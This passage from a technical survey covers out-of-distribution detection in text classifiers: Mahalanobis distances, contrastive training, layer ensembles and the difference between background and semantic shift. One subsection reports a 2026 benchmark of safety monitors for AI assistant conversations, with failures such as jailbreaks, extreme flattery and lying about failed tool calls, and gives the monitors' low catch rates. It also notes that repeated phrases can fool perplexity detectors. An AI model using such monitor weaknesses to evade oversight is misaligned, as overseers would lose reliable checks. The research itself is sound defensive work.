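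Here $I$ is the identity matrix, and $\text{tr}(\hat\Sigma)/d$ is the average variance per direction, $\bar\lambda$. The principal directions stay the same, but each variance $\lambda_i$ becomes $(1-\alpha)\lambda_i + \alpha\bar\lambda$. Talur and colleagues set $\alpha = 0.1$, so a direction with an estimated variance of zero now gets a tenth of the average. The matrix is invertible again, and the distance now includes the directions that the pseudoinverse had dropped. A squared deviation along one of them counts ten times as much as one along a direction of average variance.

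They also tried the Ledoit–Wolf method, which calculates $\alpha$ from the data, and the Van Ness method, which keeps only each feature's variance and sets correlations to zero. Both gave results close to those of shrinkage. The table shows AUROCs with five examples per intent, averaged over 20 random training sets.

| Dataset | Distance, pseudoinverse | Distance, shrinkage | Energy score | MSP |
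|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROSTD | 85.1% | 94.4% | 93.9% | 92.1% |
| ROSTD, coarse labels | 71.4% | 94.9% | 93.4% | 93.0% |
| SNIPS | 76.6% | 90.2% | 88.9% | 89.3% |
| CLINC150 | 94.3% | 94.8% | 95.0% | 94.1% |

Shrinkage greatly improves the distance score when there are few classes. On the coarse version of ROSTD, where the whole training set is 15 requests, the gain is over 23 points. On CLINC150 the gain is only half a point, as expected when the pseudoinverse already covers most of the directions. With ten examples per intent, CLINC150 supplies up to 1,350 independent deviations, and shrinkage makes no difference (96.1% with or without it).

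The advantage over other scores is much smaller. Shrinkage beats the energy score by 0.5 to 1.5 points on three datasets and loses narrowly on CLINC150. On those three, the results varied by about three points or more between training sets. With so few examples, the energy score is a reasonable choice too, and it needs no covariance matrix.

### Detection as the list of intents grows

Adding intents gives the covariance estimate more data, but it also fills up the feature space. When Talur and colleagues increased the number of known CLINC150 intents from 3 to 20, the smallest distance from an OOD request to a class mean shrank by 20%, and detection became harder.

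Xu, Kang and Lü (2026), in *A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method for Out-of-Scope Intent Detection*, report a similar trend for a recent form of the distance score. They object to the cost of large language models for this task and to the sensitivity of such models to the wording of the prompt. Their detector uses MiniLM, a sentence encoder with 22 million parameters, without further training. (Its developers had already trained it contrastively, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar vectors.) The method splits each intent into two clusters, since people can phrase the same request in quite different ways. It then measures a Mahalanobis distance without correlations, so there is no matrix to invert. Each cluster $k$ has a radius $r_k$, equal to the average distance of its training requests from its center plus a multiple of their standard deviation. A request counts as OOD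 if it lies outside every cluster:

$$\min_k \frac{d_k(x)}{r_k} > 1$$

The multiple is the one setting that they chose with the help of OOD requests.

They measured detection by the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged requests that are OOD with the share of OOD requests caught. On CLINC150, the detector's F1 was 95.0% with 25% of the intents known, 92.0% with 50% and 87.1% with 75%. It beat all seven rival methods at each level. Xu, Kang and Lü write that every method's F1 falls as more intents are known, and they attribute this to growing overlap in meaning between known and unknown requests. In their own results, however, MSP's F1 on CLINC150 rose from 59.3% to 63.9%.

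F1 also depends on the share of test requests that are OOD, which falls as more intents become known. A detector that catches 90% of OOD requests and wrongly flags 5% of normal ones has an F1 of 94% when 75% of the test requests are OOD, but 88% when 25% are. So a fall like the one in their results could occur even if the detector had become no worse at telling OOD requests from normal ones.

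## Training encoders for detection and combining layers or models

Most of the text detectors described so far score the features of a classifier trained only to predict the correct label. The alternative is to change the training so that it arranges the features to suit a detector.

Zhou, Liu and Chen (2021), in *Contrastive Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pretrained Transformers*, did this with *contrastive* losses, which compare training examples with one another. Their method needs no OOD data. The encoder minimizes a sum of two losses,

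$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{ce}} + \lambda \mathcal{L}_{\text{cont}}$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{ce}}$ is the ordinary classification loss, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{cont}}$ is a contrastive loss, and $\lambda = 2$ in the main experiments.

### Two contrastive losses

Both losses work on a batch of $M$ training texts. For text $i$, let $P(i)$ be the other texts in the batch with the same label, $N(i)$ those with a different label, and $A(i)$ the two sets together. The *supervised contrastive loss*, which researchers had already used for images, scales each feature vector to length one. With $z_i$ for the result, it is

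$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{scl}} = -\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \frac{1}{|P(i)|}\sum_{p \in P(i)} \log \frac{\exp(z_i^\top z_p/\tau)}{\sum_{a \in A(i)} \exp(z_i^\top z_a/\tau)}$$

This loss is a softmax over the other texts in the batch. It is low when a text has a higher cosine similarity to its own class than to other classes. Once that gap is wide enough, the gradient almost vanishes and the classes stop moving apart.

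Zhou and colleagues wanted the classes to keep separating, so they proposed a *margin loss* on the unscaled vectors $h_i$, which have $d$ dimensions:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{margin}} = \frac{1}{dM}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\Big(\frac{1}{|P(i)|}\sum_{p \in P(i)} \|h_i-h_p\|^2 + \frac{1}{|N(i)|}\sum_{n \in N(i)} \big(\xi - \|h_i-h_n\|^2\big)_+\Big)$$

The subscript + means that negative values count as zero. The first part pulls texts of the same class together. The second penalizes two texts from different classes if their squared distance is below the margin $\xi$. A fixed margin cannot be tuned well without OOD data, so $\xi$ is set for each batch to the largest squared distance between two texts of the same class. If $\xi$ is 9, a pair from different classes at a squared distance of 5 incurs a penalty of 4, and a pair at 12 incurs none.

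The margin shrinks as the vectors within each class move closer together. The margin loss would be zero if every text had the same vector, so the classification loss has to prevent this.

### When compact classes help

Making classes more compact helps the Mahalanobis distance detect OOD texts only if the features of in-distribution texts contract more than those of OOD texts. The distance is already scaled by the data's spread, so if training halved every feature value, including those of OOD texts, all distances would stay the same.

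Suppose that normal requests have a standard deviation of 2 in some direction, and an OOD request lies 6 from the nearest class mean in that direction. The OOD request is three standard deviations away, which adds 9 to its squared distance. If training reduces the standard deviation to 1 and the OOD request stays where it was, the contribution rises to 36. If training also moves the OOD request to 3 from the mean, the contribution is still 9. A text from an unrelated task may well stay where it was, but a request that differs from a known intent in one detail is more likely to move with that intent because it shares most of its features.

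### Near-perfect detection of unrelated texts

Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-large separately on four datasets: short film reviews (SST-2), long film reviews (IMDB), questions sorted by the kind of answer they seek (TREC-10), and newsgroup posts on twenty topics (20 Newsgroups). The OOD texts came from the datasets for the other tasks and from four collections of sentences for translation and natural language inference. SST-2 and IMDB have the same labels, so neither served as OOD data for the other.

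They compared MSP, the energy score and the Mahalanobis distance with a *nearest-neighbor cosine score*, which needs neither class means nor a covariance matrix:

$$s_{\cos}(x) = -\max_i \, \cos\big(f(x), f(x_i)\big)$$

Here the $x_i$ are stored normal texts, and an input counts as abnormal if it resembles none of them. The table gives AUROC and then FPR95, averaged over the four datasets.

| Score | Classification loss only | With supervised contrastive loss | With margin loss |
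|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 94.1% / 35.0% | 90.4% / 46.3% | 93.0% / 33.7% |
| Energy | 94.0% / 34.7% | 90.5% / 43.5% | 93.9% / 31.0% |
| Nearest-neighbor cosine | 98.2% / 9.7% | 97.7% / 13.0% | 99.0% / 3.8% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 98.5% / 7.3% | 98.3% / 10.5% | 99.5% / 1.7% |

Changing the score helped more than changing the training. Replacing MSP with the distance cut the FPR95 from 35.0% to 7.3%, and the margin loss then lowered it to 1.7%. On SST-2 alone, the margin loss lowered it from 18.3% to 0.6%. The supervised contrastive loss made all four scores worse on average. Neither loss changed classification accuracy much.

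These OOD texts must have been easy to separate, because the detector reached these figures with a crude covariance estimate. Zhou and colleagues fitted the Gaussians on only 872 validation reviews for SST-2 and 545 validation questions for TREC-10, while the encoder's vectors have 1,024 dimensions. They therefore had to use the pseudoinverse, which drops at least 154 directions for SST-2 and 485 for TREC-10.

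They also ran a harder test, in which they withheld one class of TREC-10 or 20 Newsgroups during training and used it as the OOD set. With the margin loss, the distance had AUROCs of 76.6% and 78.5%, about one point higher than without it. But on TREC-10, the margin loss also raised the distance's FPR95 from 56.1% to 61.3%.

### What the layers of a language model add

Lee and colleagues' Algorithm 1 added up distances from several layers, on the grounds that early layers of an image network keep details that later ones discard. Language models also spread information over their layers, which researchers have studied by *probing*, or training a small classifier to predict a property of a text from one layer's features. Cho, Park and colleagues (2022) recount in *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection in Natural Language Understanding via Implicit Layer Ensemble* that such studies found grammatical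 information to be most prominent in BERT's middle layers and information about meaning to be spread across all its layers. The best layer for detection may therefore depend on what makes a text unusual.

The weights are hard to choose. Lee and colleagues' logistic regression cannot fit them from normal texts alone, and on images, fitting them with the wrong OOD examples could make the detector worse than guessing. Equal weights need no tuning, but then a layer with large, uninformative distances can outweigh the others.

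*Unsupervised Layer-wise Score Aggregation for Textual OOD Detection* (2023) tested ways of combining scores from a model's layers on about 180 pairs of datasets in four languages. With the Mahalanobis distance, the last layer alone had an average AUROC of 92%, while a plain average over the layers had 74%. The paper also trained anomaly detectors on the training texts' scores, one per layer, to learn which combinations are normal. One such detector, an isolation forest, splits the data at random and flags points that take few splits to separate from the rest. It raised the AUROC to 94% without any OOD examples.

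Nearest-neighbor cosine scores were easier to combine. Their AUROC was 92% at the last layer, 93% with plain averaging, and 99% with the best learned combination. Cosines always lie between −1 and 1, so no layer can dominate through scale alone. The printed formula compares each training text with a set that includes the text itself, which gives a similarity of one at every layer, so a reimplementation should exclude that text from the set. The OOD texts came from different datasets than the normal ones, so the 99% is weak evidence of how well the method detects unseen classes within one dataset.

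For image models, *Mysteries of the Deep* (2025) likewise selects and combines layers without training, using an entropy criterion. It reports consistent gains on near-OOD and far-OOD images. The gains depend on the network's design, and layers vary especially widely in contrastively trained models such as CLIP.

### A harder split of CLINC150

Cho and colleagues tested layer ensembles on requests that are much harder to tell apart. They trained BERT on a random half of CLINC150's intents and used the other half as OOD, then did the same with Banking77, a dataset of 77 closely related banking intents. In an easier test, they trained BERT on CLINC150 and took the OOD requests from SNIPS, with overlapping intents removed. Their layer ensemble adds up the Mahalanobis distances from all 12 layers with equal weights, after passing every layer but the last through tanh. The table shows FPR95.

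| Training and score | CLINC150, half the intents | Banking77, half the intents | CLINC150, OOD from SNIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification loss, distance at last layer | 39.3% | 56.2% | 20.3% |
| Classification loss, distance at all layers | 40.1% | 60.5% | 11.5% |
| Zhou and colleagues' method, distance at last layer | 35.6% | 55.2% | 13.6% |
| LaCL, nearest-neighbor cosine | 26.6% | 35.7% | 8.1% |

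The layer ensemble nearly halved the errors on SNIPS, but it did no better than a single layer on the CLINC150 split and worse on Banking77. One exception was CLINC150 with three quarters of its intents known, where the ensemble raised the AUROC from 91.6% to 93.2%.

### LaCL: combining the layers during training

The last row of the table is Cho and colleagues' own method, layer-agnostic contrastive learning (LaCL). It trains the layers to contribute to one joint vector, so that the detector computes only one score:

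1. Make two versions of each training request. One is the original and the other is a translation into German and back. Both have a random span of text hidden.
2. Run both versions through BERT and average the token vectors in each layer, which gives 12 vectors of 768 numbers.
3. Compress each of these to 64 numbers with a small two-layer network, and join the results end to end into one vector $z = [c^1, c^2, \dots, c^{12}]$, which again has 768 numbers.
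4. Apply the supervised contrastive loss to $z$. Every layer feeds directly into $z$, so every layer receives a direct training signal.
5. Add a penalty when neighboring layers duplicate each other. For position $d$ in the compressed vectors of layers $\ell$ and $\ell+1$, the correlation over the batch is

$$r_d^{\ell} = \frac{\sum_b c_{b,d}^{\ell}\, c_{b,d}^{\ell+1}}{\sqrt{\sum_b (c_{b,d}^{\ell})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_b (c_{b,d}^{\ell+1})^2}}$$

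and the penalty is the sum of all the correlations of at least 0.5.

The method gives a new request the label of the training request with the most similar $z$ and uses the cosine similarity between them as the confidence score. It has no softmax layer. On the CLINC150 split, it labeled 98.0% of normal requests correctly, compared with 96.7% for the ordinary classifier.

Combining layers accounts for only a small part of the improvement. On Banking77, contrastive training with altered copies of the requests lowered the FPR95 from 55.4% to 39.6%. The compression network lowered it further to 37.6%, and the correlation penalty to 35.1%. The lower layers helped somewhat, since leaving out the first six at test time raised the FPR95 to 37.3%. But roughly 16 of the 20 points came from contrastive training. That is surprising because the same loss made detection worse in Zhou and colleagues' experiments.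 However, they used it alongside the classification loss and without altered copies, and no experiment isolates which difference mattered.

The Mahalanobis distance works less well than the cosine score on LaCL's features. On Banking77, its FPR95 was 47.7%, compared with 35.7% for the cosine score. Cho and colleagues attribute this to the missing softmax, but a softmax does not guarantee Gaussian features, so its absence can be at most part of the explanation. The cosine score needs more storage, however. With 7,500 training requests, it must keep about 5.8 million numbers, around nine times as many as the class means and covariance matrix that the Mahalanobis distance needs.

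### Why the near-perfect results did not carry over

Zhou and colleagues' method had an average FPR95 of 1.7% in their own tests and about 36% in Cho and colleagues' test on the CLINC150 split. Cho and colleagues used a smaller encoder, but that explains little of the gap, because the margin loss with a BERT of the same size had an FPR95 of only 8.1% on the original tests. The choice of OOD texts matters far more. The original tests compared texts such as film reviews and newsgroup posts, which differ in subject, style and length, while the two halves of CLINC150 are alike in all three. Zhou and colleagues' tests with withheld classes had already shown that detection is much harder when the texts are this similar.

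Contrastive training also uses only the known labels, so neither loss trains the encoder to make distinctions that matter only for an unseen intent. The large number of classes may add to the problem. In a random batch of 128 requests from 75 intents, a request has on average fewer than two others of its own class, so the margin loss has few pairs to pull together. LaCL avoids this shortage by including an altered copy of every request in the batch.

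Even LaCL accepts more than a quarter of the OOD requests on this split. Cho and colleagues examined its errors on CLINC150's own OOD requests and found that it relied heavily on keywords. It assigned "where can i find cheap rental skis nearby" to car rental and "what oil is best for chicken" to oil changes. Xu, Ren and colleagues' detectors had accepted the chicken question too. Such shortcuts arise from repeated words in the training data. For example, "text" appears in 96 of the 100 training requests for the intent of sending text messages. LaCL also flagged normal requests with typos or slang, such as "what's your bday".

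### Averaging every token and layer

A much simpler way to use all the layers needs no retraining. Encoders such as BERT place a special token at the start of each text, and a classifier normally uses only that token's vector from the last layer. Chen, Bi and colleagues (2022), in *Holistic Sentence Embeddings for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection*, average the vectors of all $n$ tokens in all $L$ layers instead:

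$$f_{\text{avg}}(x) = \frac{1}{Ln}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\sum_{j=1}^{n} h_\ell^j$$

They then compute the usual Mahalanobis distance on this one vector. They use Zhou and colleagues' four datasets, slightly different OOD texts, and RoBERTa-base.

| Vector used for the distance | Average AUROC | Average FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| First token, last layer | 96.7% | 17.4% |
| All tokens, last layer | 97.0% | 14.8% |
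| First token, all layers | 97.4% | 13.3% |
| All tokens, all layers | 99.3% | 3.1% |

Each kind of averaging helps a little, and together they remove most of the errors. Computing a separate distance at each layer and combining the scores did almost as well (3.8%) but takes more computation. Chen and colleagues also searched for the best subset of layers on the test data, which a real user could not do. Using all the layers instead lowered AUROC by only 0.3 points.

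The same experiments cast some doubt on how reliably the margin loss gives near-perfect results. Chen and colleagues measured an average FPR95 of 12.5% with this loss, while Zhou and colleagues had reported 2.0% for the same encoder. Chen and colleagues trained for 5 epochs instead of 10, and on 6,920 SST-2 reviews instead of 67,349.

Averaging helps mainly with background shift. AUROC rose from 69.9% to 97.6% with SST-2 as the normal data and the long IMDB reviews as OOD. It rose only from 83.4% to 83.8% on news stories from unseen categories, and from 97.6% to 97.9% on CLINC150's OOD requests. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to the general linguistic information that averaging preserves.

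Text length may be a large part of that information. A probe predicted sentence length from the averaged vector with 91% accuracy, compared with 49% from the standard vector. IMDB reviews average 230 words, while SST-2 reviews average 19. On product reviews, which average 20 words, the AUROC rose much less, from 75.5% to 82.3%. A sentiment classifier may also classify long film reviews correctly, so flagging them is not always useful.

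*AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) replaces the plain average over tokens with attention pooling, which can give some tokens more weight than others. This lowered the best FPR95 from 27.8% to 4.7% for a model that summarizes news articles, but only from 77.1% to 70.4% for English-to-French translation.

### Several models, or one model several times

A detector can also combine whole models. A *deep ensemble* consists of several networks trained separately, with different random starting weights and a different order of the training data. *Monte Carlo dropout* imitates this with one network. Dropout switches off random features during training, and this method leaves it on afterwards, so that each run on the same input gives a slightly different answer. With $K$ models or runs, the simplest score averages the softmax probabilities and takes the largest:

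$$\bar p(c \mid x) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k(c \mid x), \qquad \text{confidence} = \max_c \, \bar p(c \mid x)$$

*Uncertainty-Aware Reliable Text Classification* (2021) uses nearly the same recipe as a baseline on text, averaging the top probability over ten dropout runs. Suppose there are two intents, and three models give the first one probabilities of 90%, 90% and 10%. The average is 63%, so the disagreement has lowered the confidence. Three models that all say 63% would get the same score, though, even though they agree. To measure disagreement alone, one can use the entropy $H$, which is high when probabilities are spread evenly:

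$$I(x) = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} H(p_k)$$

This is zero when all the models give the same probabilities, however doubtful they are.

*A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022) compared these methods on CLINC150 using BERT-base. The running times come from an earlier version, *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (2020).

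| Method | AUROC | Time per request |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | 89.7% | 10.4 ms |
| Monte Carlo dropout, 10 runs | 93.8% | 85.6 ms |
| Deep ensemble, 10 models | 96.4% | 84.5 ms |
| SNGP, single model | 96.9% | 17.4 ms |
| Ensemble of SNGP models | 97.3% | not reported |

Both ways of combining predictions clearly helped, but each made detection about eight times slower. A deep ensemble also requires training and storing ten sets of weights, while dropout needs only one. In Podolskiy and colleagues' experiments, a single BERT with the Mahalanobis distance reached 97.3% on the same dataset, and Cho and colleagues' ordinary classifier matched that figure. For a short request, computing the distance adds less than a thousandth to BERT's arithmetic. The comparison across papers is rough because the single model in the table is weaker than even Podolskiy and colleagues' bag of words.

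Ensembles can miss inputs far from the training data, and adding more networks does not fix this. In a toy problem with two classes, ten networks all put the boundary in roughly the same place. They disagreed near the boundary, but on either side of it they agreed confidently, even far from the data.

SNGP tries to correct this within a single network. It limits how much the encoder can squash differences between inputs, which is almost the opposite of making classes compact. Many networks consist of blocks that compute $x + g(x)$. If a change in the input changes each $g$ by at most $\alpha$ times as much, with $\alpha < 1$, then after $B$ blocks

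$$(1-\alpha)^B \|x-x'\| \;\le\; \|h(x)-h(x')\| \;\le\; (1+\alpha)^B \|x-x'\|$$

so two different inputs cannot end up with identical features. The guarantee is weak in deep networks: for $\alpha = 0.5$ and 12 blocks, the lower factor is about 0.0002.

SNGP also replaces the final layer with an approximate Gaussian process, whose uncertainty grows away from the training data. With $\Phi$ for the random cosine features that this layer computes, the variance for class $k$ is

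$$\text{var}_k(x) = \Phi(x)^\top \Big(I + \sum_i p_{ik}(1-p_{ik})\,\Phi(x_i)\Phi(x_i)^\top\Big)^{-1} \Phi(x)$$

where $p_{ik}$ is the predicted probability of class $k$ for training example $i$. This is a close relative of the Mahalanobis distance, with the identity matrix $I$ doing the work of shrinkage. On CLINC150, limiting the squashing raised the AUROC from 89.7% to 92.2%, the new final layer alone raised it to 94.1%, and both together gave 96.9%.

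### Ensembles and distances in a 2026 safety monitor

Ensembles did worse in a recent test on much larger models. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) studied *guard models*, which read a conversation between a user and an AI assistant and judge whether it is unsafe. They trained these models on a deliberately narrow set of examples and tested them on seven kinds of failure missing from that set, such as jailbreaks, extreme flattery and lying about failed tool calls. They set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of safe, familiar conversations.

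| Monitor, based on Gemma 2 9B | Unsafe conversations caught, average of seven sets | Safe Swahili conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One guard model | 38.8% | 0.0% |
| Five guard models, highest score | 37.1% | 0.0% |
| Guard model and perplexity | 43.1% | 10.9% |
| Guard model and Mahalanobis distance | 44.8% | 98.4% |

The five guard models gave highly correlated outputs, so the ensemble behaved much like a single model. Models also have fewer ways to disagree with two labels than with the 150 intents of CLINC150, which may be why BERT ensembles did better there. The Mahalanobis distance, computed from a single Gaussian fitted to the guard model's features on safe conversations, caught six points more than the guard model alone. It helped little with the hardest failures, raising the share of insecure code caught from 0% to 1.8%.

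Feng and colleagues also weighted the two scores without OOD data. They added the distance to the guard model's score, giving the distance the largest weight that did not reduce the share of familiar unsafe conversations caught. This method does not limit false alarms on unfamiliar safe conversations. The distance flagged 98.4% of the safe conversations that they had machine-translated into Swahili. Adding 20 Swahili conversations to the data used to fit the Gaussian cut this to 7.6%, and the average share of unsafe conversations caught stayed at 44.8%.

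## Different kinds of shift call for different scores

A safe conversation in Swahili can be OOD because the language is unfamiliar, even though a known label ("safe") still fits it. A request in familiar language can also be OOD if it asks for a service that the assistant does not offer, because no known label fits it. Arora, Huang and He (2021) distinguished these two kinds of shift in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* and found that they call for different scores.

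### Background shift and semantic shift

Arora and colleagues divide the features of a text into semantic features $\phi_s$, which help determine the label, and background features $\phi_b$, such as genre or style, which have the same distribution whatever the label is.

A background shift changes the subject of the text but not the features that determine its label. For example, a classifier trained to tell praise from criticism in film reviews might receive "A beautifully written book", where "beautifully" still signals praise. A semantic shift introduces a class the model has never seen. An assistant that books flights might receive "Can I get a meal voucher for the delay?", which sounds like its other requests but matches none of the intents it was trained to recognize.

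If the two parts are independent, the background cancels out of an ideal classifier's output:

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{p(\phi_s \mid y)\,p(\phi_b)\,p(y)}{p(\phi_s)\,p(\phi_b)} = \frac{p(\phi_s \mid y)\,p(y)}{p(\phi_s)}$$

MSP is the largest of these probabilities, so in this ideal case a background shift does not affect it. Perplexity is computed from the probability of the whole text, $p(x) = p(\phi_s)\,p(\phi_b)$, so changes in either part affect it. This is a drawback when only the semantic part has changed, because ordinary variation in the background adds noise.

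Real text does not divide this neatly, and Arora and colleagues acknowledge that the division is a simplification. For example, "unpredictable" is praise when it describes a film's plot but a complaint when it describes a car's brakes.

### Perplexity compared with MSP

To test the prediction, they fine-tuned two models of similar size on the same ID texts, RoBERTa-base for MSP and GPT-2 small for perplexity. For semantic shift, they held out classes from HuffPost news stories and from DBPedia, a collection of Wikipedia descriptions. For background shift, they kept the task the same but changed the source of the texts. The tasks were sentiment classification, with film reviews from SST-2 and IMDB and business reviews from Yelp, and natural language inference, in which the model judges whether one sentence follows from another. The table shows seven of the 14 pairs.

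| ID and OOD texts | Shift | AUROC, perplexity | AUROC, MSP | Change in accuracy on OOD texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News, five classes and the rest | Semantic | 60.2% | 78.9% | No correct label exists |
| DBPedia, four classes and the rest | Semantic | 75.4% | 88.8% | No correct label exists |
| SST-2 and Yelp | Background | 98.7% | 57.5% | +0.6 points |
| IMDB and Yelp | Background | 77.9% | 67.1% | −0.1 points |
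| Yelp and SST-2 | Background | 98.9% | 85.9% | −9.3 points |
| SNLI and RTE | Background | 94.6% | 78.7% | −22.6 points |
| MNLI and RTE | Background | 68.0% | 76.5% | −8.3 points |

MSP won both semantic-shift comparisons, and perplexity won 11 of the 12 background-shift ones. The DBPedia result depends on the measure, though, because perplexity raised fewer false alarms than MSP on that dataset with thresholds that caught 95% of the OOD texts.

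The classifier labeled Yelp reviews slightly more accurately than its own test reviews, so its confidence was justified, and MSP's poor result on SST-2 and Yelp is not really a malfunction.

Arora and colleagues then varied the amount of shift. They appended 25 to 200 words of unrelated text to SST-2 reviews, using Wikipedia text for the ID versions and online comments for the OOD versions. As the added text grew longer, perplexity separated the two groups better, while MSP responded much less. For semantic shift, they started with the 40 most frequent news classes as ID and moved them to the OOD side ten at a time. MSP improved as more classes moved. Part of that gain may have come from an easier classification task, since a classifier with ten classes has fewer chances to be unsure about an ID story than one with 40.

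Arora and colleagues repeated one comparison for each kind of shift with models of about 350 million parameters, three times the original size. On IMDB and Yelp, MSP from the larger classifier detected shifted inputs almost as well as perplexity did, perhaps because a larger model also represents some background features. On the news classes, model size made little difference.

### Repetition lowers perplexity

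Both scores did badly on most *challenge datasets*, which researchers build to expose a model's weaknesses. One set appends "and true is true" five times to the first sentence of each MNLI pair. Perplexity had an AUROC of 19.6% there, far below the 50% expected from guessing, because repeated phrases are easy for a language model to predict. Its AUROC was 4.5% on pairs that differ mainly in one word and its antonym. MSP stayed near 50% on both sets. Arora and colleagues note that an attacker could use repetition to get past a perplexity detector.

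Scoring a text by its total log probability, instead of the average over tokens, causes a different failure. The total falls with every added word, so a short text looks more normal than a long one. With IMDB as the ID data and the much shorter SST-2 reviews as OOD, this score had an AUROC near zero.

### Distance scores on both kinds of shift

Features can carry background information that the final probabilities leave out, so a distance score might handle both kinds of shift. *Classical Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Benchmark in Text Classification Tasks* (Baran, Baran and colleagues, 2023) compared eight scores on RoBERTa-base. These included the distance to the nearest training texts and ViM, which combines features with logits, but not the Mahalanobis distance. The semantic pairs came from three groups of newsgroups (computers, politics and sports), and the background pairs came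 from the three review datasets that Arora and colleagues used. These are average AUROCs over six pairs of each kind.

| Score | Semantic shift | Background shift |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 93% | 82% |
| Energy | 96% | 81% |
| Nearest neighbors | 97% | 92% |
| ViM | 98% | 91% |

The energy score outperformed MSP only on semantic shift, as expected, since both scores use only the logits. The two scores that use features did better on both kinds of shift, with a larger gain on background shift.

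No single distance suits every shift equally well. Li and colleagues showed this with ImageNet models by choosing, for each OOD set, how many principal components the Mahalanobis distance should use. Tuning the distance this way raised the AUROC by more than ten points on average, although they computed the components from ID and OOD images together, which a real detector could not do. The components that were best for one OOD set also made detection worse on others, so choosing them requires knowing what kind of OOD input to expect.

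### Is fine-tuning needed?

Fine-tuning also changes which shifts a distance can detect. In *Is Fine-tuning Needed?*, Uppaal, Hu and Li (2023) computed distances with a pretrained RoBERTa-base without updating its weights. They used the ID texts only to estimate the class means and covariance, or as stored neighbors. They compared this approach with three kinds of fine-tuning and with Zhou and colleagues' contrastive method.

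With 20 Newsgroups as the ID data, the Mahalanobis distance on the pretrained features had an FPR95 of 0.0% on six of seven OOD datasets and 1.2% on the seventh, IMDB. On RTE, the best fine-tuned model had 24.8%. (The idea was not entirely new, since Xu, Ren and colleagues had already measured distances in an unadapted encoder.)

The result reversed when the in-distribution and out-of-distribution texts came from the same news dataset and differed only in class. The pretrained features then gave an AUROC of 55.0%, barely better than guessing. The table shows the FPR95 of the Mahalanobis distance during ordinary fine-tuning (an epoch is one pass through the training data).

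| Fine-tuning | 20 Newsgroups, OOD from RTE | IMDB, OOD from SST-2 | News, OOD from unseen classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 0.4% | 93.9% |
| 1 epoch | 22.1% | 25.4% | 62.6% |
| 10 epochs | 28.5% | 61.8% | 47.9% |

The angles between features help explain this. In the pretrained features for 20 Newsgroups, the class means were only 1.5° apart on average, while a typical post was 4.3° from its own class mean. The classes therefore overlapped in one tight cluster, and texts from another source fell outside it. After ten epochs, the class means were 92° apart and posts were 14° from their own mean. Each class now had its own cluster, and many OOD texts fell between them. News stories from unseen classes had been inside the original cluster, so the pretrained features separated them poorly.

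Uppaal and colleagues recommend stopping fine-tuning early. On IMDB this barely affects accuracy, which was 93.8% after one epoch and 93.9% after ten. On 20 Newsgroups, stopping after one epoch lowers accuracy from 85.8% to 79.1%. Stopping early is bad advice for unseen news classes, because further training improved both accuracy and detection.

Keeping the encoder frozen and training only a final layer also worked poorly, reaching about 61% accuracy on 20 Newsgroups after 100 epochs, compared with 86% after ten epochs of full fine-tuning. A system could instead use a frozen encoder to detect new sources and a fine-tuned one to classify inputs and detect unseen classes, but every input would then have to pass through both encoders.

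### What should a detector flag?

Detecting SST-2 reviews almost perfectly with a model trained on IMDB is useful only if someone wants those reviews flagged. Zhou and colleagues would not flag them. They count a text as OOD only if its true class is missing from the training labels, since a model can still classify a known class from a new source. *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Detection in NLP* (Lang, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) also concentrates on unknown classes. It leaves changes of source and style to domain generalization, the study of models that keep working when their inputs change.

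The two fields use the same data for opposite purposes. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) lists SST-2 and IMDB as a training set and test set for generalization, where the goal is to label the unfamiliar reviews correctly. In the background-shift tests above, a detector is supposed to reject those reviews.

Other researchers want a detector to flag any unfamiliar source. The textbook *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) gives the example of a classifier trained on cats and dogs. It counts even a dog as OOD if the dog's breed was missing from the training set and the dog looks very different from those in the set. Baran and colleagues have in mind a company that processes documents automatically but sends every shifted one to a human expert.

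Accuracy results give some support both to flagging background shift and to ignoring it. The SST-2 classifier labeled 94.4% of Yelp reviews correctly. If a detector flagged 950 of 1,000 Yelp reviews, and errors were spread evenly, people would check about 897 reviews that the classifier had already labeled correctly. But the SNLI classifier's accuracy fell from 90.1% on SNLI to 67.5% on RTE, so a warning would have been valuable there. The size of the background shift is not enough to tell whether accuracy will fall. Among MNLI's genres, a model trained on articles from the magazine *Slate* was more accurate on fiction, government reports, telephone conversations and travel guides than on *Slate*.

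Zhou and colleagues' definition suits a sentiment classifier that has to work on many kinds of reviews, or a voice assistant whose users phrase the same request in different ways. Flagging every new style would make such a system much less useful. The broader definition suits medical or financial work, where mistakes have serious consequences and experts are available to check the flagged cases. It also suits inputs from a new source on which nobody has measured the model's accuracy. A few hundred labeled examples from that source could be enough to decide whether to keep flagging it.

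Trying to satisfy both definitions can backfire. *Outlier exposure* trains a classifier to be uncertain about a collection of OOD examples. In Li and colleagues' test on CIFAR-10, it improved detection of most unseen classes but lowered accuracy by over 10% on altered images of known classes. Lang and colleagues call for researchers to study detection and generalization together, since most applications need both.

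### How test pairs make detection look solved

Researchers often borrow OOD texts from another dataset instead of commissioning new ones or holding out classes. Borrowing is easy, but the two datasets usually differ in much more than their classes.

Length is an obvious difference. The newsgroup posts in Baran and colleagues' three groups average between 219 and 407 words, while Chen and colleagues give an average of nine for CLINC150's OOD requests, so counting words would probably separate most of them. In Uppaal and colleagues' test with newsgroup posts, the pretrained model perfectly detected every OOD set except IMDB, whose reviews are also long.

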